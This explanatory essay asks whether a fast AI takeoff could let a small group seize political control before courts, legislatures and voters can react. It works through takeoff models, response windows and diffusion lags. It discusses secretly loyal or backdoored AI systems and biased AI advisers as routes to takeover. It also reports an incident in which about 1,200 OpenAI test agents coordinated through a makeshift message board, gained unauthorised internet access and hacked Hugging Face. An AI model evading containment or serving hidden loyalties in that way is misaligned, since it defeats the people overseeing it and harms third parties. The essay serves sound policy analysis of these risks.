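# Speed of AI Progress and the Reaction Time of Courts, Legislatures and Publics

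## Why fast progress is thought to help a small group, and gradual progress its opponents

Courts, legislatures and voters need time to act, and so does a group that wants to put itself beyond their reach, because it has to build the means to do so and then use them. Researchers call the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human experts to far exceeding them "takeoff". The argument is that the group may finish before anyone can stop it if takeoff lasts months, while a takeoff of many years would give its opponents longer to see what is happening and push back.

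Most of this argument comes from four works. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, gives the most detailed account of how a few people could use AI to take over a state. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists concentrated power among several problems that would arrive too quickly for existing institutions. Hadshar restated the case for general readers in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) warns that sudden acceleration could severely erode checks on power. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The four works are not fully independent, since Davidson and Hadshar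 each contributed to two of them.

The reasoning needs five things to hold:

- Progress speeds up sharply once AI systems do most of the work of AI research.
- The speed-up widens the lead of whoever is in front, and only a few people control that lead.
- Those people can turn it into political control within months.
- Courts, legislatures and voters do not speed up to match.
- No safeguard already in place stops the group without a fresh decision by somebody.

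Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for a sharp speed-up is mixed and in places indirect. If the speed-up never happens, the argument about speed does not apply, although a small group could still gain a long lead in some other way.

### What a small group would gain

"AI-Enabled Coups", a Forethought paper, argues that even dictators depend on soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policy, and workers to keep the economy running. Any of them can refuse, and historically such refusals have held rulers back. Advanced AI could remove this dependence in three ways. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey the leader alone. A developer could train systems that appear to serve their buyer while secretly serving someone else. Or a few people could have sole use of AI that is better than everyone else's at strategy, persuasion, weapons research and hacking.

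Of the three, exclusive access matters most to the argument about speed, because it requires no deployment outside the developer. The authors acknowledge that obedient or secretly loyal systems threaten the state only after governments and armies have deployed them on a large scale. That takes procurement, testing and money, and a short takeoff leaves little time for it, although the authors expect war scares and military competition to speed it up.

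Access to the most capable AI could narrow to fewer projects and to fewer people within each project. Rising costs would leave fewer organisations at the frontier (building the most capable AI of the time), governments might merge the remaining ones for security reasons, and the first project to automate AI research could gain a large lead over the others. Within a project, access to the most dangerous capabilities would probably be restricted, but a chief executive or head of state could get around the restrictions. Automated research would also replace the human researchers who need access to the best models today.

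Companies already use their models internally for months before releasing them. Once progress accelerates, Forethought's researchers write, "a delay of months could represent an enormous capabilities gap". They add that leaders could conceal the gap, because in April 2025 nothing required companies to disclose what their internal models could do. California, New York and the European Union have since introduced reporting rules, but Chan and colleagues judge that these either cover the internal use of AI for research inadequately or leave open what developers must report.

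Their own account of the danger is more general. They argue that governments, companies and the people inside them can restrain one another only as long as none of them is far better than the rest at planning and carrying out plans. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. People with secret access to frontier systems might use them to target key decision-makers with persuasion. Over a longer period, automating the functions of the state could reduce the number of people whose agreement a ruler needs. Only the first two dangers depend directly on speed.

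The gap between the group's AI and its opponents' AI is what counts. Davidson made this point in an August 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He said that a head of government who tries to escape constitutional limits usually has to manoeuvre for a long time against the courts and other bodies that resist. Powerful AI helps the head of government most if the opponents cannot get anything similar. If both sides have it, each gets better advice, but the struggle goes on much as before.

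No one knows how large an advantage AI would give in such a struggle. The Forethought paper says it is unclear how far AI will surpass people in political strategy and persuasion. It still recommends that developers share those capabilities widely, because a large advantage is a serious possibility.

### Why speed enlarges a lead

Suppose one developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If progress becomes ten times faster, that three-month lead is worth thirty months of progress at today's pace. The rival may later speed up just as much, but by the time it reaches the leader's earlier position, the leader has advanced by another thirty months' worth, so the gap remains.

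Chan and colleagues model how AI progress could speed up tenfold, using estimates of how strongly extra research effort has raised it in the past. They assume that AI systems do all the research, and they ignore shortages of computing power and data. In their model, the first doubling of software quality (roughly, how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing) takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times faster, so a year of progress at the old rate takes about five weeks.

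If two developers follow that curve three months apart, the leader's software is about 1.6 times as good as the rival's when the rival starts. By the time the leader's pace has risen tenfold, its software is roughly 11 times as good, calculated from the same figures, even though the rival has made no mistakes.

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point with a toy model of two economies that follow the same curve, *e* raised to the power *t*ⁿ, with one a fixed time ahead of the other. If *n* is 1, growth is exponential, and the leader stays larger by the same multiple. If *n* is 2, growth itself accelerates. With a head start of one unit of time, the leader is then about 20 times larger at time 1 and about 150 times larger at time 2.

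The mathematics is sound, but whether AI follows such a curve is uncertain. In the model that Chan and colleagues use, the outcome depends on *r*, which measures how far growth in research effort outpaces the growing difficulty of new discoveries. Progress accelerates and leads grow when *r* is above 1, and progress fades when it is below 1. The central estimates for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but for two of those fields the range of plausible values reaches below 1. *r* must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits.

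But the rival is still only three months behind in calendar time. If the leader does nothing decisive in those three months, the rival reaches the capabilities the leader has now, and if progress has meanwhile levelled off, it catches up. So the leader has to use its lead within a few months or find a way to lengthen it. Forethought suggests the leader could lengthen it by buying up chips, lobbying for rules that hold back competitors, or sabotaging rivals. 80,000 Hours likewise says a lasting advantage depends on rivals starting far enough behind or on the leader making a very large first jump.

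A lead can also come from merging projects. Forethought researchers estimate that if a government combined its country's AI projects into one, that project could stay ahead for many years, whatever the pace of progress.

### Institutions on a human clock

If every process in history sped up by the same factor, the same events would happen in the same order on earlier dates. MacAskill and Moorhouse start from this observation and ask which processes would stay slow. They imagine the technological change of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. On that schedule, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". The effect would be the same if the century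 kept its real length but everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Some delays come from rules. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration was trying to hurry, but almost a month passed between the announcement of trial results for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and the agency's key meeting on emergency authorisation. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one cause may have been a requirement to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance.

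AI can also speed up institutions, and Chan and colleagues recommend bringing AI systems into policy work for that reason. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that very capable AI advisers might help a good deal, but they think human brains and institutional schedules would still limit how fast institutions can act. That seems truer of some steps than others. Software could cut the time needed to draft a bill or search a million documents from weeks to hours, but it cannot bring forward an election whose date is fixed by law, and judges would still have to read even a perfect brief.

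In the 80,000 Hours profile, Hadshar argues that if progress is very fast, perhaps only those with the best AI systems and the most computing power will be able to follow events. Everyone else would rely on AI advisers, whose makers might have biased the advice in their own favour, deliberately or through carelessness. Outsiders would then take longer to notice a problem, while the small group's own work went faster.

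Chan and colleagues describe a related imbalance in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to one patient at a time. Political checks are similar to vaccines in this respect, because many people must act in turn before a check takes effect. The premise that institutions will not keep up looks like one of the safer of the five.

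### The response window

The parts of the argument fit into a single comparison. Start the clock when takeoff begins. The group can have political control in its hands, at the latest, when takeoff has ended and it has had time to turn the new capability into control. Call that second stretch the conversion lag. Outsiders can begin to respond only at the first warning sign, meaning the first event or fact visible to them from which they could infer that somebody is concentrating control. The time from that sign until nobody can reverse the result is the response window:

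*response window ≤ takeoff length + conversion lag − time that events stay hidden*

Against it stands the response time, which runs from the warning sign until a check takes effect:

*response time = time to notice + time to decide + time to enforce*

A check works only if the response time fits inside the response window.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that takeoff lasts 12 months, the conversion lag is 6 months, and events stay hidden for the first 4 months. The response window is at most 12 + 6 − 4 = 14 months. If a legislature then needs 2 months to notice, 10 to decide and 4 to enforce, it takes 16 months and acts at least two months too late. If takeoff lasts 36 months and nothing else changes, the window grows to at most 38 months, and the same legislature has up to 22 months to spare.

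The table applies the same invented figures to four takeoff lengths. The last column gives the number of complete 16-month responses that would fit consecutively in each window.

| Takeoff length | Response window (at most) | Compared with a response time of 16 months | Complete responses that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | 10 months too late | 0 |
| 1 year | 14 months | 2 months too late | 0 |
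| 3 years | 38 months | 22 months to spare | 2 |
| 10 years | 122 months | 106 months to spare | 7 |

With these numbers, the legislature loses if takeoff takes less than 14 months and has a chance if it takes longer.

A month gained through earlier disclosure, a faster decision or slower AI progress helps the legislature equally. In the 12-month case, the legislature would act just in time if events came to light 2 months earlier, or if it took 8 months to decide instead of 10. When the legislature is close to acting in time, a modest change in secrecy or procedure matters as much as a modest change in the speed of AI. When takeoff is very fast or very slow, it matters very little. In a 4-month takeoff, perfect openness adds 4 months to the window, but the legislature is still 6 months late.

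The window is an upper limit because the group could start converting capability into control before takeoff ends. If it starts halfway through the 12-month takeoff, it finishes at month 12, and the window shrinks from 14 months to 8. The group also might not need the final, most capable systems, because moderately capable ones might be enough.

The window can also open earlier. If developers had to report how much of their research is done by AI systems, as Chan and colleagues recommend, the first warning sign could come before takeoff begins, and the hidden time would be negative. A check can also extend its own window. An order that stops the group from installing its systems in a ministry for six months adds six months to the conversion lag, even though it settles nothing.

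This is why several writers put so much weight on preparation. In the example, the legislature spends 10 of its 16 months deciding. A safeguard it had already enacted would need no new decision, so the response time would fall to 6 months, just enough to succeed even with a 4-month takeoff. The Forethought paper recommends that AI systems refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, and that several providers supply military AI so that no single person controls enough of it to seize power. It adds that many people who could seize power might never plan to, and would act only if an easy opportunity arose. Rules that keep such opportunities from arising could prevent many attempts, even if a determined leader could have removed those rules.

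Chan and colleagues warn that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. The premise that no safeguard will be ready therefore depends mostly on what governments and companies do before takeoff, and it could be false if they start early enough.

### What gradual progress gives the opponents

The idea that a slower takeoff spreads power more widely predates the current alarm. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, described a long-running dispute among people trying to forecast human-level AI. Some expected a breakthrough inside a small group, which they called fast takeoff, while others expected a continuous acceleration spread across many actors. Christiano sided with the second camp. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the slightly worse AI first. That AI would already transform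 the world and give its owners growth and military strength close to what the best AI could provide. The first group with the best AI would therefore face many rivals nearly as strong.

Christiano's slow takeoff was slow only by comparison. By his definition, which MacAskill and Moorhouse quote, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. Scott Alexander made the same point on Astral Codex Ten in 2023, when he compared AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, a continuous slope that no one would want to ski down. He was reviewing a model by Davidson that estimated about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

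The 2018 dispute also linked the speed of AI progress to how widely advanced systems are held, though the two can vary separately. A fast takeoff might happen at several companies at once, each with many customers, and a slow one might happen inside a single state project. In Christiano's picture, opponents are protected because many actors hold nearly equal systems, which gradual progress makes more likely but does not guarantee.

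The gap between leaders and followers can now be measured. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, found that the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models since January by an average of four months on its combined index of capability. That is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had put the lag at three months. The lag is longer in cyber capabilities, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026.

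Open models' four-month lag is about 3% of a ten-year takeoff and 11% of a three-year one. A four-month takeoff is over by the time open models reach the level at which it started. In this respect a gradual takeoff is much safer, even if the lag doesn't shrink.

The four-month figure understates the distance to the true frontier, though, because Epoch compares models that outsiders can test, while companies use newer ones internally. The true lag is longer by however long the leader holds its best model back. The figure also reflects the fact that leading companies now sell access to most of what they build, and they might stop selling their most dangerous capabilities. A downloadable model is also of limited use to an opponent without the computing power to run many copies of it. Forethought argues more generally that sharing a model does not equalise much where a few people hold the computing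 power.

Relying on rivals as a check is also risky. Chan and colleagues note that a state that sees another about to gain a decisive advantage may threaten or launch a pre-emptive strike. Gradual progress lowers this danger to the extent that nobody expects to fall hopelessly behind within a few months.

A longer takeoff helps regulators in a different way, by giving them more rounds of trial and error, which is largely how they learn. Each round takes an incident, an inquiry, a rule and another incident that tests the rule. Chan and colleagues' example of the loss of human oversight shows how the first two steps can go. Roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been kept apart during cyber tests coordinated through a makeshift message board, obtained unauthorised internet access and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI gave its account in July 2026, and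 outside investigators published theirs in August.

Those agents were strong enough to cause a public incident but too weak to make it irreversible, though nobody was using them to seize power. Under gradual progress, regulators can expect many such incidents before the stakes become extreme. Chan and colleagues add that AI may become superhuman in fields such as mathematics or hacking well before it is superhuman in general, which would also leave more time to respond. In the table above, a regulator that needs 16 months per round completes no rounds in a one-year takeoff, two in a three-year takeoff and seven in a ten-year one.

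Gradual progress also gives voters a better chance to respond. The United States elects its House of Representatives every two years, so a three-year takeoff must include a congressional election, while a four-month takeoff has about a one-in-six chance of including one. Hadshar, in the 80,000 Hours profile, fears that very fast progress could leave election cycles too slow to have much influence. Elections help only if voters know what is at stake, and a long takeoff lets people see AI used in their own workplaces before the decisive vote.

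Slower automation also lets officials and soldiers keep the power to refuse for longer. In the AXRP interview, Davidson described American military personnel as strongly opposed to breaking the law and loyal to the Constitution, so their help in a seizure of power would be very hard to get. He thinks mature democracies have so far been fairly robust against military coups, but clearly less so against heads of government who dismantle the limits on their own office. A slower takeoff gives such leaders more time too. Governments could also use the extra years to install the obedient systems that Forethought worries about. More time to respond helps only the people who use it, and checks on power can erode over a decade even without a takeoff.

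### The weakest premise

The premise with the least evidence is that a small group could turn superior AI into political control within months. The literature supports it mainly with scenarios. Measured trends and an explicit model support the premise of acceleration, though the results are uncertain, and there is a great deal of historical evidence that institutions are slow.

The scenarios are often slower than the argument requires. In the one that opens Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile, a fictional company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029 and sets off an intelligence explosion, a dramatic acceleration of progress caused by AI doing AI research. Its competitors begin their own within months. The government then merges American AI development under a council, and by 2035 the executives of two companies quietly steer the council's decisions. In the terms of the response window,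 takeoff plus conversion takes about six years and the hidden time is nearly as long. Speed gives Apex its first advantage but plays only a small part in what follows. The six years include three congressional elections and a presidential one, but these checks fail because nearly all news, analysis and advice by then passes through systems the executives control.

Physical steps slow conversion as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect industrial growth to become explosive eventually, as robots build more robots, but to start comparatively gradually, because people would have to help build the first capable machines. They estimate that building a power station or an advanced factory takes one to three years, leaving permits aside, and cite a Tesla plant in Shanghai, finished in ten months, as the extreme case. If control depends on new equipment at that scale, a conversion lag of 6 months looks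 too short. With a lag of 12 months, the window in the invented example of a one-year takeoff is 12 + 12 − 4 = 20 months, and the legislature that was two months late would be four months early.

Forethought's paper predicts that a leading project could put more thought into military research in a few months than the rest of the world manages in a decade. It also says that today's slowness is a safeguard, because others notice anyone who builds up armed force. If AI and robots did the design and manufacture with few people involved, that would shorten the conversion lag and lengthen the time the build-up stays hidden. The combination would be severe, but it requires robots that can do the work of a whole industry, and the paper says the AI it has in mind is far more capable than anything that exists.

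Other routes to power use persuasion, legal strategy or control of information and need no factories, so a group might turn an AI lead into power sooner. But these routes depend on people being persuaded, or giving way, faster than anyone has yet observed.

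## How short an AI takeoff could be

With the invented figures above, the legislature cannot act in time if takeoff lasts less than 14 months, but might if it lasts longer. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, AI progress becomes ten times faster within about 17 months. Because that is close to 14 months, modest changes in the assumptions could determine whether the legislature acts in time. The 17 months start when AI systems do all the work of AI research and end when progress reaches tenfold speed, whereas takeoff ends when AI far exceeds human experts, which may happen earlier or later.

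### The feedback loop

Developers can improve AI by using more computing power ("compute") or by improving software, which includes algorithms, training data, code and the tools that surround a model. New chips and data centres take years to build, but developers can use better software in the next round of research almost at once. The shortest estimates of takeoff therefore describe a feedback loop in which better software speeds up software research on a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson set out an early version of this argument in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

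In this loop, capable AI systems do research that improves AI software. With the better software, the same chips can run more AI researchers, or more able ones, which then improve the software again.

The AI research workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would equal the work of about 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way. By comparison, frontier companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

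### What *r* measures

More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because the easiest discoveries come first. Chan and colleagues describe the balance with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

*dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ*

Here *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour adds to the rate of discovery, and β (beta) measures how much harder discoveries become as software improves. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, and the percentage growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to *A^(λ−β)*. The returns to research effort, *r*, equal λ/β. Each doubling of software quality therefore takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, the same time if *r* equals 1, and more time if *r* is below 1.

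The estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past progress in three areas of AI research with the number of people publishing in them. The 90% ranges are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. The 17-month figure uses the averages of their central estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. Each doubling then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, which gives the 76% mentioned earlier.

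A λ of 1.40 is odd. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the usual assumption, which is that λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. Keeping *r* at 1.39 but setting λ to 1 stretches the 17 months to about 23. (Ord uses the letter *r* for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β. It also has its turning point at 1, but the two scales are not interchangeable.)

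Chan and colleagues list possible errors in both directions. Ho and Whitfill's data come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the gains they credit to research may have come from more chips, which would make the estimate of *r* too high. The data also leave out most improvements made after the main training run, which would make it too low.

### From *r* to a length of time

There is no agreed measure of how much software must improve for AI to go from matching experts to far exceeding them. The table therefore uses two sizes of takeoff, a 360-fold improvement, which is where the 17-month calculation ends, and a 130,000-fold improvement. For comparison, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts GPT-4's effective training compute, meaning physical compute multiplied by gains in efficiency, at 100,000 to a million times that of GPT-2, released about four years earlier.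 The table applies the equation above with a first doubling of 4.5 months and β set to 1.

| *r* | 360-fold improvement | 130,000-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.7 years | 24 years |
| 1 | 3.2 years | 6.4 years |
| 1.2 | 2 years | 2.6 years |
| 1.39 | 17 months | 19 months |
| 1.9 | 10 months | 10 months |

The size of the takeoff greatly affects how long it lasts when *r* is 1 or less, but hardly affects it when *r* is well above 1, because the later doublings then take almost no time.

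All these times are also proportional to the length of the first doubling. Eth and Davidson judged in 2025 that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and if the first doubling takes six months, the 17 months become 23. But suddenly adding a workforce of millions could raise the pace on the first day. If full automation immediately made progress four times faster, the 17 months would shrink to a little over four.

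It is also unknown how far away the physical limits are. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated many possible outcomes and estimated the limit by interviewing people about how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain. One of them later agreed with a commenter that the simulations should have used a much wider range for this limit, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. By the reasoning in the table, a higher limit would add many doublings but little time.

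### What could slow the loop

*r* accounts only for diminishing returns. Shortages of compute and data, tasks that AI cannot do, and steps that take a fixed time could also slow research.

Compute is the most serious of these constraints, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Millions of AI researchers would share a fixed number of chips.

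Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute that experiments need. Chan and colleagues answer that the same algorithms reduce the compute needed for frontier training runs in the same proportion. If experiments have to grow in step with those runs, the limited data available suggest that software progress alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion. The dispute depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work at full scale. Sometimes they can, but some advances show their value only in very large models. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that training algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Gains that appear only at large scale would slow if developers stopped adding chips.

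Data matter less in fields where a computer can check the answer. In mathematics and coding, models already learn from their own attempts because software can mark each one right or wrong. AI research has some of this advantage. Biology does not, and politics probably does not either. A hacking attempt succeeds or fails within minutes, while it may take months to learn whether a strategy has outmanoeuvred a court. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a "narrow" acceleration, limited to tasks that are easy to check, more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration could give a small group superhuman hackers long before superhuman political strategists.

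Tasks that AI cannot do may end an acceleration early. Suppose that two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by almost half, then stops falling until somebody improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect such episodes, which they call "growth spurts", because AI will be better at some parts of research than at others. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites critics such as François Chollet, who argue that diminishing returns or other basic constraints would prevent an explosion altogether. Chan and colleagues, however, point to a theoretical model in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks. Nobody has the data to say which tasks will resist automation.

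Training runs also take time, currently three months or more. Developers can partly avoid this delay by improving a finished model, or by using more efficient methods to reach the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far either approach can go.

### Time around the loop

Ord shows mathematically why these fixed delays matter. In the equation that gives the 17 months, doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 19 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen. Researchers expect the model to fail before then, and his paper examines how.

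The generation time is how long one round of AI improving itself takes. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AIs doing research double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and computing power becomes infinite after four years. This happens only because the generation time shrinks towards zero. If each round takes at least some minimum time, however short, only a finite number of rounds can happen by a given date, and capability stays finite however much each round adds.

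An AI system can improve itself in seconds by rewriting the software tools around it, but Ord thinks these changes would soon stop yielding gains if the model itself stayed the same. Designing a better training run takes months, and designing the next generation of chip-making machines can take decades. He therefore finds it plausible that, in an intelligence explosion, progress would speed up as AI systems replaced human researchers, then settle at a fast but steady rate once the time between generations of AI stopped falling, and finally level off.

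That limit affects the end of an explosion more than its beginning. With the same growth equation and Chan and colleagues' averages, the pace would rise tenfold in about 15 months if feedback were instant, 18 months if each new system could join the research only after three months, and 24 months if the delay were six months. Months-long training runs would delay a tenfold acceleration but not prevent it. Ord warns that a tenfold speed-up, even with no further acceleration, would deliver a decade of progress every year and bring many of the same dangers.

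### Whether the loop sustains itself today

All these figures describe what happens after AI has taken over AI research completely. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. Cunningham works at METR, which measures how well AI systems work on their own.

One estimate of when AI progress could sustain itself uses Epoch AI's combined capability index, on which doubling the efficiency of training algorithms adds about 4.5 points. It assumes, from past growth rates, that research effort must double with each doubling of efficiency to keep the same pace. Progress then sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research about 15% more productive, because the 4.5 points gained from each doubling roughly double research effort.

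The measured gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not shown clear productivity gains from AI. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working four times as fast with a later model. If that figure is right, each point makes them about 9% faster. Doubling efficiency would then raise research effort by only about half, and progress would slow without new staff or chips. The true gain may be lower still, because Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high and human labour is only one part of research.

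This is less reassuring than it looks. The 9% is an average over a period in which the gains were rising, and the latest models may already be worth more per point. The threshold also assumes a return to research of exactly 1, and that return is the same ratio as *r*. Chan and colleagues' average of 1.39 would lower the threshold from 15% to about 11%, and an *r* of 1.9 would lower it to about 8%, which the reported gain already exceeds. The two papers count research inputs differently, so the substitution is rough, but it shows that on present data the gain may be just short of the threshold or already past it.

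### What the measured trends can show

METR measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, in human working time. Chan and colleagues report that this length at first doubled about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects that take human experts several months.

METR's tasks take at most 16 hours of human work, and METR does not use them to estimate longer horizons. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, five doublings beyond that limit. Ord adds that even a system with an infinite time horizon would only be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test. Such a system could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

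The faster trend does not prove that AI is speeding up its own development either, because growth in staff and chips alone could explain it. Frontier companies were doubling or tripling their staff each year over much of this period, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year.

Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI handled with only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. Its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Increasing code output is easier than increasing discoveries, however, and technical workers surveyed by METR estimated their own productivity gains at 1.4 to 2 times. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging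 tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

Forecasters have considered an acceleration possible but unlikely. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Both groups made their forecasts before most of the automation at Anthropic.

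Better data would narrow the uncertainty, but Ord argues that no amount of measurement could remove it, because whether growth runs away depends on how the loop behaves later as well as now. Monthly gains of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would look like the start of an explosion, but they also fit a curve that never shoots up to infinity. A regulator who saw these figures would know that progress was accelerating but not how much time was left to act. Ord suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times, especially for training, because these would show how much room remains for further acceleration.

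### The four reference durations

The estimates support comparing takeoffs of 4 months, 1 year, 3 years and 10 years. Each length reflects different assumptions, and all are measured from when AI roughly matches human experts.

A 4-month takeoff requires the most favorable conditions for the fastest developer. Progress would have to be about four times faster than today from the first day, and *r* would have to be about 1.4. A workforce of millions might provide the initial jump. But four months is only enough time for one training run of the present length, so most of the gains would have to come from improving a finished model. This duration deserves the least weight of the four, but a takeoff this fast would be too damaging to leave out.

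A 1-year takeoff corresponds to an *r* between about 1.4 and 1.9 with no serious bottleneck, for which the table gives 10 to 19 months. It is also roughly the speed of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which superhuman AI programmers lead to superintelligence within the same year. The model is better evidence than the scenario, which is a detailed story. The model uses the central estimates of *r* and omits most of the frictions, so one year is a reasonable guess for a takeoff with few obstacles.

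Several different assumptions lead to a takeoff of about 3 years. An *r* of 1.2 gives 2 to 2.6 years. An *r* of 1.39 gives 2.5 years if the first doubling takes eight months, which was the average for language models between 2012 and 2023. The smaller takeoff would take just over three years with no acceleration. Davidson's 2023 model also produced about three years, although it started from AI that could readily automate only 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. Because so many different assumptions give similar results, 3 years gets the most weight, with 1 year not far behind.

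A 10-year takeoff requires progress to slow down, because even the larger takeoff would take about six years at today's pace. Progress would slow if *r* were below 1, as two of Ho and Whitfill's three ranges allow, if a shortage of chips held back experiments, or if governments deliberately limited development. However, better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips, which would counteract a slowdown. Ten years is therefore less likely than 1 or 3 years, but better supported than 4 months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also describes a "century in a decade", but that refers to how quickly technology in general would advance once AI could do research, and it is compatible with any of the four takeoff lengths.

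## How long it takes to turn AI capability into political control

AI gives nobody political control, however fast it improves, until somebody uses it and other people either come to rely on it or cannot resist it. The conversion lag therefore covers three steps (capability, deployment and dependence), each slowed by different things.

A capability exists once a developer has a system that could help somebody rule, for example by running a tax office or breaking into a rival's network. A raw model usually cannot do such work until engineers build a product around it, connect it to the records and machines it needs, and find out where it fails.

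Deployment means an organisation uses the system for real work. In a ministry or an army, officials must find the money, choose a supplier, test the product and clear the supplier's staff to handle secrets. Lawyers must check whether a machine may lawfully make the decisions it would be given. Systems that move or fight also need factories, robots and electricity.

Becoming dependent on AI is usually the slowest step. A ministry can switch off a bad system and return to its old way of working if it still employs its officials, but not if it dismissed them five years ago. Until they are dismissed, officials can also refuse to cooperate, leak to journalists or quietly carry on by hand. Force and hacking don't require dependence, because a system can defeat people who never relied on it.

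### Why diffusion may take decades

The main case for a long lag is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society only as fast as people and organisations could change. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building products, deciding to use a product, and diffusion, the wider spread that may require new laws, norms and kinds of firm. They argue that faster invention does not speed up the other stages.

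The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argued in September 2025 that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so society has many chances to intervene and need worry less about how fast capabilities grow. If that is right, the argument that AI is moving too fast for courts, legislatures and publics to respond is much weaker.

Safety is one reason for the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do or experience, such as who will commit a crime. Most still rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods, partly because complex models fail in ways that tests miss. The health-software company Epic made a sepsis-prediction tool that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which helps only after someone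 has spotted the illness.

Where mistakes have serious consequences, developers cannot let a system practise freely. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice, but this took over two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand each round of driving on real roads.

Organisations also have to rearrange their work. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained from it only once they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so each one may have to learn to use AI for itself. Public bodies can be even slower. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century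 technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising have become plain.

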